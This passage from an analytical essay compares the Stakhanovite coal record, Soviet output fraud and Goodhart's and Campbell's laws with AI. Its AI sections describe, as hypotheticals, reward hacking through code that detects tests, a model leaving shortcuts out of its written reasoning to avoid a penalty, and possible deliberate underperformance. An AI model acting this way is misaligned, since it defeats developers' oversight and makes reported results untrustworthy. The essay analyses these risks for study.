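The best argument that the two laws fit is that the organisers put so much effort into raising one man's tally. On the night of the record, he had an entire coal face and the help of a section head and two proppers. If the organisers had only wanted to test a better way of mining, they could have reported the result as 34 tons per man. They reported 102 because a large individual figure was worth more to them. Once the state began rewarding such figures, managers elsewhere did the same with worse effects, and other workers stood idle while Stakhanovites used up the available work. The rewards had distorted the process that the output figures were supposed to monitor, which is Campbell's second effect.

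The coal was apparently real, though, and the whole coal face probably produced more than usual that night. Eight or nine miners normally worked it. At seven tons each (the norm) to eight (the mine's average per drill), they would have produced 56 to 72 tons a shift. The record shift produced 102, about 40 to 80 per cent more, with fewer men, so a higher proxy came with more of the goal. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that separates cases where pursuing a proxy still helps the goal from cases where it does harm. Stakhanov's first shift seems to be a helpful case, while the record-setting of January 1936 looks more like a harmful one.

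The party's role also makes it harder to call the record a case of Campbell's law. *Campbell's Law*, a general article on the subject, attributes the problem less to decision-makers than to the people they evaluate, who change their behaviour or manipulate the data. At Central Irmino, the party organiser himself planned the shift, and Ordzhonikidze openly credited a whole brigade with the coal, so the record is poorly described as a subordinate deceiving a superior. It was partly propaganda, which the leadership used to persuade workers and managers that the norms were too low.

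Goodhart noted in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim a success. This describes the later movement quite well, but it describes the first record less well because no authority had set a target for one man's shift.

On this evidence, Campbell's law describes well what happened to records after September 1935. Goodhart's original law applies to a narrower mistake, that of treating records made with helpers as evidence of what a miner could do alone, and then using them to set his norm. The misleading number came from the first record, but nobody had yet used it to control anything.

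### Staged records and fabricated ones

A staged record involves real output produced under special conditions, while a fabricated one reports output that does not exist. Soviet managers often fabricated output by including fictitious goods in a report so that a plan appeared fulfilled. These additions were called *pripiski*, from a verb meaning "to add on", and the economic historian Mark Harrison studied them using court and party records in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010). Managers had a strong motive, since missing a monthly target by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary.

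Plans had the force of law, so padding a report was a crime. In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree that ordered prosecutors and courts to stop treating it leniently. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, and sentenced four to death. In the ten cases where Harrison could work out the proportion, the fraud averaged a quarter of the plan. The campaign was over within a year, and its 160 trials were few for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories.

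In normal times the party dealt with such cases itself, and far more gently. Harrison found 101 investigations by its central control commission covering 1943 to 1962, and the investigators considered 88 of them substantiated. Four out of five ended in a transfer to another post or something milder.

Fabrication usually needed accomplices, because a buyer who received no goods would notice. Local party leaders often helped. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported its August plan complete on the last day of the month, but did not finish it until 15 September. It was then even further behind on September's plan, and the provincial party secretary told the director to catch up quietly. The factory reported success again and won third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved and began to grumble, which probably exposed the fraud.

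The largest scandal concerned meat. In December 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising annual deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Ryazan province, south-east of Moscow, made ambitious promises, and other provinces followed. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials also counted deliveries that had not yet arrived, and counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. Reported deliveries rose sharply, but the meat did not reach the shops. Larionov shot himself, and the scandal became public in January 1961. In May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

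Ryazan resembles the Stakhanovite movement in some ways. A local party official produced a very high figure, the national leadership celebrated it, and other places had to compete. But households in 1960 could see that there was no meat, whereas Stakhanov's mine apparently had coal to show for its record. Stakhanov's record was also too conspicuous to be typical *pripiski*. In 16 party cases where Harrison could see what managers had claimed, the median claim was 100.9 per cent of plan. Managers who lied had good reason to claim just enough, because a larger claim would attract attention and, through the ratchet effect, lead to a higher target. The organisers at Central Irmino claimed more than 1,400 per cent of a norm and wanted the figure widely publicised.

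This doesn't clear them of their own miners' accusation that someone had added other men's coal to Stakhanov's total. Moving coal from one miner's tally to another's leaves the mine's total unchanged, so buyers would still have received their coal, and an auditor comparing reports with deliveries would have found nothing wrong. Stakhanov's record would have been false without any *pripiski* in the plan report. Harrison's evidence can't settle whether this happened, and his two sets of cases begin in 1943. He cites party investigations of false reporting from 1934 and 1937, so false reporting existed in Stakhanov's time, but nobody knows how common it was.

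### Did cheating distort the growth figures?

Padding also affects how far anyone can trust the national output figures for 1935 and 1936. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of "equal cheating". He accepted that false reports inflated the level of Soviet output, but saw no reason why managers would cheat more in one year than in another, so he concluded that the reported growth rate should be about right. For example, if true output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5 per cent in both years, the reports show 105 and 115.5, and growth is still 10 per cent. If they add 5 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, the reports show 105 and 121, and growth appears to be just over 15 per cent.

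As Harrison recounts, other economists doubted the assumption early on. Gregory Grossman complained that it occupied an "unmerited throne", and both he and Stephen Shenfield suggested that managers would cheat more when plans were more ambitious. Harrison's cases support these doubts because they come in three waves, peaking during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. The frauds also tended to be larger in years with more of them, which suggests that cheating itself increased and not just enforcement. Figures for single years are therefore less reliable than those for long-run growth, which Harrison thinks padding is unlikely to have biased much, because some schemes only borrowed output from the following month and officials were supposed to correct the frauds they found.

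Equal cheating is least likely to hold in periods like the first months of the Stakhanovite campaign, because the pressure to report success rose suddenly. Some of the fall in reported coal output between December 1935 and June 1936 could have occurred because managers padded the December figures and could not keep doing so. There is no direct evidence of this, and exhausted miners and disrupted pits would have produced the same pattern.

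## Does the comparison with AI systems hold?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) who want a Soviet example of a bad measure usually choose a nail factory or a shoe factory rather than a coal mine. In the nail story, a factory with a target for the number of nails makes only tiny ones, and when planners change the target to weight, it makes a few giant ones. In the shoe story, a factory with a target for pairs makes only small sizes, because the same material makes more small pairs than large ones.

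These stories are partly jokes. The giant nail appeared around 1960 in a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine Krokodil, with a caption saying that nobody needs such a nail but it fulfils the plan at one stroke. In the early 1960s Time told the nail story as a hypothetical, without naming a factory, and added that a quota in rubles would give Russia its first solid gold nail factory. The story about tiny nails has slightly better support, since Newsweek reported in 1957 that a manager in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, had beaten his quota by making only small nails, but that is one report in a foreign magazine. For shoes, Meyer Kron's memoir describes a factory that labelled cut but unassembled leather as complete shoes, which is closer to *pripiski* than to making small sizes.

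The general pattern is better documented than either story. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1977 that such targets made Soviet sheet steel notoriously thick and heavy, and that glass planned in tons was too heavy and paper too thick. Research papers on AI safety often use examples from elsewhere. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses the cobra bounty story, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses school exams and a city where tailless rats were soon running around.

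Few texts on AI seem to mention Stakhanov by name. One exception, *The new Stakhanovites* (Machajewski, 2026), is about people whom algorithms manage, not how AI systems behave. Outside AI, *When Work Becomes a Metric, Metrics Risk Becoming the Work* (Belludi, 2025) draws a lesson for managers from the movement.

Stakhanov's record also differs from the nail story, in which the factory met its target by making the wrong product. His coal was as useful as anyone else's, but the claim that he had produced it alone was misleading. How well his case fits AI therefore depends on whether it is compared with employees who must use AI, models that developers train on a proxy, or test scores that a model reaches under special conditions.

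### Employees with an AI quota

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that built an AI assistant for its office, sales and research staff. Only 14.8 per cent of them tried it in its first month, March 2025. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

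By the end of June, 59.1 per cent of employees had used the assistant at least once. But of the monthly query totals above zero, 12 per cent were exactly 200 and 95 per cent were no higher than 220. Employees also left many of their queries until the deadline, with 7 to 8 per cent of the month's queries made on each of the last working days, compared with about 3 per cent on each day in the first half.

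Gong and colleagues had the full text of every query and found that 31 per cent either repeated one of the employee's own earlier queries that month or had nothing to do with work. They used a language model to classify the queries by relevance to work, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The true share of filler could be higher, because only exact duplicates counted as repeats, or lower, because some employees may have repeated a question hoping for a better answer.

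In July headquarters halved the target to 100 after complaints that 200 took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding, and others treated it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare how each employee's queries changed after a switch with how queries changed over the same months in branches that still required 200. Branch characteristics did not predict when a branch would switch, which makes the comparison more credible.

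The lower target cut usage by 28.7 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26.0 of that drop. Useful queries fell by only 2.7, which is not distinguishable from zero, although the margin of error includes a fall of about 12. Among the roughly 500 sales employees whose results the researchers could see, monthly sales rose by 7 per cent. That estimate is based on eight branches, and the data do not show whether sales rose because staff saved time, asked better questions or avoided the rush at the end of the month.

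These employees behaved less like Stakhanov than like the managers in Harrison's *pripiski* cases, who typically claimed just enough to meet the plan. A threshold gives people a reason to reach it but little reason to exceed it. The penalties were also mild by Soviet standards. If 28.7 queries are 30 per cent of the average, employees submitted an average of only about 96 a month, counting those who submitted none. About four in ten had never used the assistant by the end of June.

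A ranking resembles the Stakhanovite race more closely because it has no threshold at which to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee built an internal leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) they used. Total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per worker, though that figure alone does not show how much was wasted. Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching.

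Machajewski is more concerned with the ratchet effect. The essay cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant trained on the best agents' chats. Agents resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced about a third more. Machajewski expects employers to turn such gains into higher quotas instead of better pay or shorter hours. This is plausible, but the essay reports results on output, customer sentiment and staff turnover, not on quotas. Turnover fell among the agents, whereas Soviet workers who disliked their conditions often left. The best agents also gained little from sharing their skill, unlike Stakhanov, who became rich and famous for his.

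### Models trained on a proxy

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its author intended. It can arise in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, if the score is the number of software tests that a program passes, a model may learn to write code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. The nail factory is a good comparison because it also met its target with a useless product.

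A penalty can also make shortcuts harder to find without reducing them. A developer who wants fewer shortcuts might penalise a model whenever it mentions one in its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In an invented example, the model takes shortcuts on 40 of every 100 tasks both before and after the penalty, but the number it mentions falls from 30 to 10. The developer would see an apparent fall of two thirds.

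A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text, and training can reinforce both. Leaving it out is closer to what Campbell's police officers did, delaying the recording of complaints until they had solved them, than to anything at Central Irmino. But the officers knew what they were doing, while a model could produce the same pattern simply by becoming less likely to write certain sentences.

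### When more optimisation does harm

Nearly every proxy is imperfect, so it matters how far a developer can safely optimise one. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang study this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using the model in which a measure M equals the goal G plus noise. They keep only the options with the highest M, such as the top 1 per cent, and calculate whether M and G are still correlated among them. If the correlation is close to zero, raising M further is useless but harmless, and they call this a weak Goodhart's law. If it is negative, options with a higher M tend to have a lower G, and they call this a strong Goodhart's law.

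The result depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose G is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5, and the noise x is never negative and averages 0.2. The noise could follow an exponential distribution, with a probability density proportional to e^(−5x), which makes large errors extremely rare. Or it could follow a power law, with a density proportional to (x + 0.4)^(−4), which makes them fairly common. The table gives the expected value of G at several measured scores.

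| Measured score M | Expected G with exponential noise | Expected G with power-law noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A higher score M goes with a better result until M reaches 1. Above that, the relationship depends on how the noise is distributed. An option with a score of 5 has noise of 4 if its G is 1, the best possible, and noise of 5 if its G is 0, the worst. Under the exponential distribution, noise of 4 is about 148 times as likely as noise of 5, so most options with that score are good. Under the power law, it is only 2.3 times as likely, so the score barely helps to tell good options from bad.

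In this example, extreme selection only brings G back towards its average of 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the options with the lowest G have the most extreme noise, and there the expected G falls without limit as M rises. They suggest that when noise has thick tails, selection can become counterproductive even if the measure and the goal are closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.99, it may be unwise to keep fewer than the top 14 per cent of options, and keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Training a model is far more selective than that, but it does not draw options at random, so these percentages cannot be used as limits for training.

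Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that under strong optimisation the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Limited data and computing power prevent a trained model from fully satisfying its objective, and the objective only approximates what the developer wanted. In their view, the resulting gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a harmless outcome, and nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The existence of this gap does not show that its errors have thick tails. Their argument also relies partly on the lack of a mathematical description of the gap, which is a better reason for caution than for predicting harm.

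*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) reaches a milder conclusion. It treats competition between people as analogous to optimisation in machine learning, and infers that there is a best level of pressure, which depends on how much information the proxy contains. In the power-law example, that level is a score of 1. The medical-device company's experience is consistent with this, since halving the quota removed mostly useless queries, but two targets are too few to locate the best one.

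### A perfect score on an adapted setup

Test scores offer a closer parallel with Stakhanov's record. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model scores 100 per cent on a reasoning test with a setup its developer has adapted for it, but 70 per cent with the standard one.

A test setup is the software that connects a model to a test. Its design can affect what information the model receives, how much of its own earlier work the model can consult and which tools it can use. Like the two proppers, the setup contributes to a result that people usually credit to one name. The effect is smaller here, because the adapted score is about 1.4 times the standard one, while Stakhanov's tally was three times his share of the team's output. But the scores are percentages and cannot exceed 100, so the ratio may understate how much the setup helps.

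The setup can also change how a model compares with its rivals. A model might score 70 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a different one, while a rival scores 80 per cent on the standard setup. Comparing the 100 per cent with the rival's 80 would put the first model 20 points ahead, although it is 10 points behind when both use the standard setup. The usual comparison of Stakhanov's 102 tons with the norm misleads in the same way.

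Both of the first model's scores are true. A customer who can use the adapted setup may care more about the higher one, just as a mine manager may care more about the coal from a whole face than about each man's share. But expecting the same performance without the support would be a mistake.

Such a score's resemblance to Stakhanov's record depends largely on disclosure. If an outside body runs the test and publishes both scores and the difference in setup, readers can judge the result. At Central Irmino, no outsider is known to have measured the coal. But disclosure does not prevent misuse. Ordzhonikidze openly credited a whole brigade, and the leadership still used individual records to argue for higher norms.

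### Where the analogy breaks down

The mine and the AI cases share some features. People reward a number that leaves out some of the work or conditions behind it, and someone may then take the best result as a guide to ordinary performance. This last feature is central to the Stakhanov case, and among the AI examples it fits the test score best. The penalised shortcuts don't involve a best result, because the problem there is what the penalty measures.

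Political staging has no clear equivalent in training. The leadership in Moscow could use Stakhanov's record as propaganda, but a developer would have no comparable use for hidden shortcuts and would encourage them only by mistake. A test setup adapted to favour a model is a closer match, because companies have a commercial interest in high scores. Even so, choosing favourable conditions and disclosing them is very different from what happened at the mine.

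Fear is also absent or much weaker in the AI cases. Soviet managers who objected to record-setting risked far more than their bonuses. Employees at the medical-device company risked a small fine, and when they complained, headquarters lowered the target. A model can learn from a penalty without fearing it, because training changes its parameters directly.

The ratchet effect depends on people looking ahead. Karpov, the aircraft worker who told a colleague to slow down, expected high output to bring lower piece rates. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's parameters change according to the rewards for its current attempts, so a harder task next month gives it no reason to hold back now. In the ratchet formula, this is like a manager with an extremely high discount rate r, who gives later losses almost no weight and so keeps almost the whole bonus, b·r/(r + λ). A model that could predict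 how developers would use its results might have a reason to underperform, but a rewarded number alone would not give it that reason.

Training also changes the system itself, while a quota mainly changes people's incentives. When the company's branches lowered their targets, repeated and off-task queries fell immediately, because the employees had always known how to ask useful questions. A Soviet miner could likewise go back to setting his own props after the record attempt. But removing a faulty penalty from a training run does not restore the model's earlier parameters. What the model learned from the penalty remains until further training changes it, and can affect the model's behaviour on unscored tasks.
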